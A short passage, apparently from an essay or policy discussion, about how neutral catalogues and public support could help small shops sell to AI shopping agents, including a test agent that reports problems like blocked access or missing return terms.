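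A neutral catalogue would let an independent shop publish its prices, stock, delivery charges and return terms once, for any agent to read. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to do this, as they did for air fares, and to limit how much extra a sponsored recommendation can cost. This works only if the catalogue doesn't sell places in its rankings. A trade association or public body might run one that charges every seller the same small fee and leaves the ranking to the agent.

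Public help for small firms would be better spent on publishing facts than on writing more persuasive descriptions. Persuasive descriptions give no seller an advantage once every seller has one, but buyers can choose better when every seller publishes a full delivered price. Some help could be very cheap. A free service could send a test agent to a shop and report problems such as "your security software blocked me" or "I couldn't find your return terms". The owner would then learn about lost orders that never appear in the shop's records. If fixing the problem cost $300 and each extra order earned $5, the shop would need 60 extra orders to recover the money.
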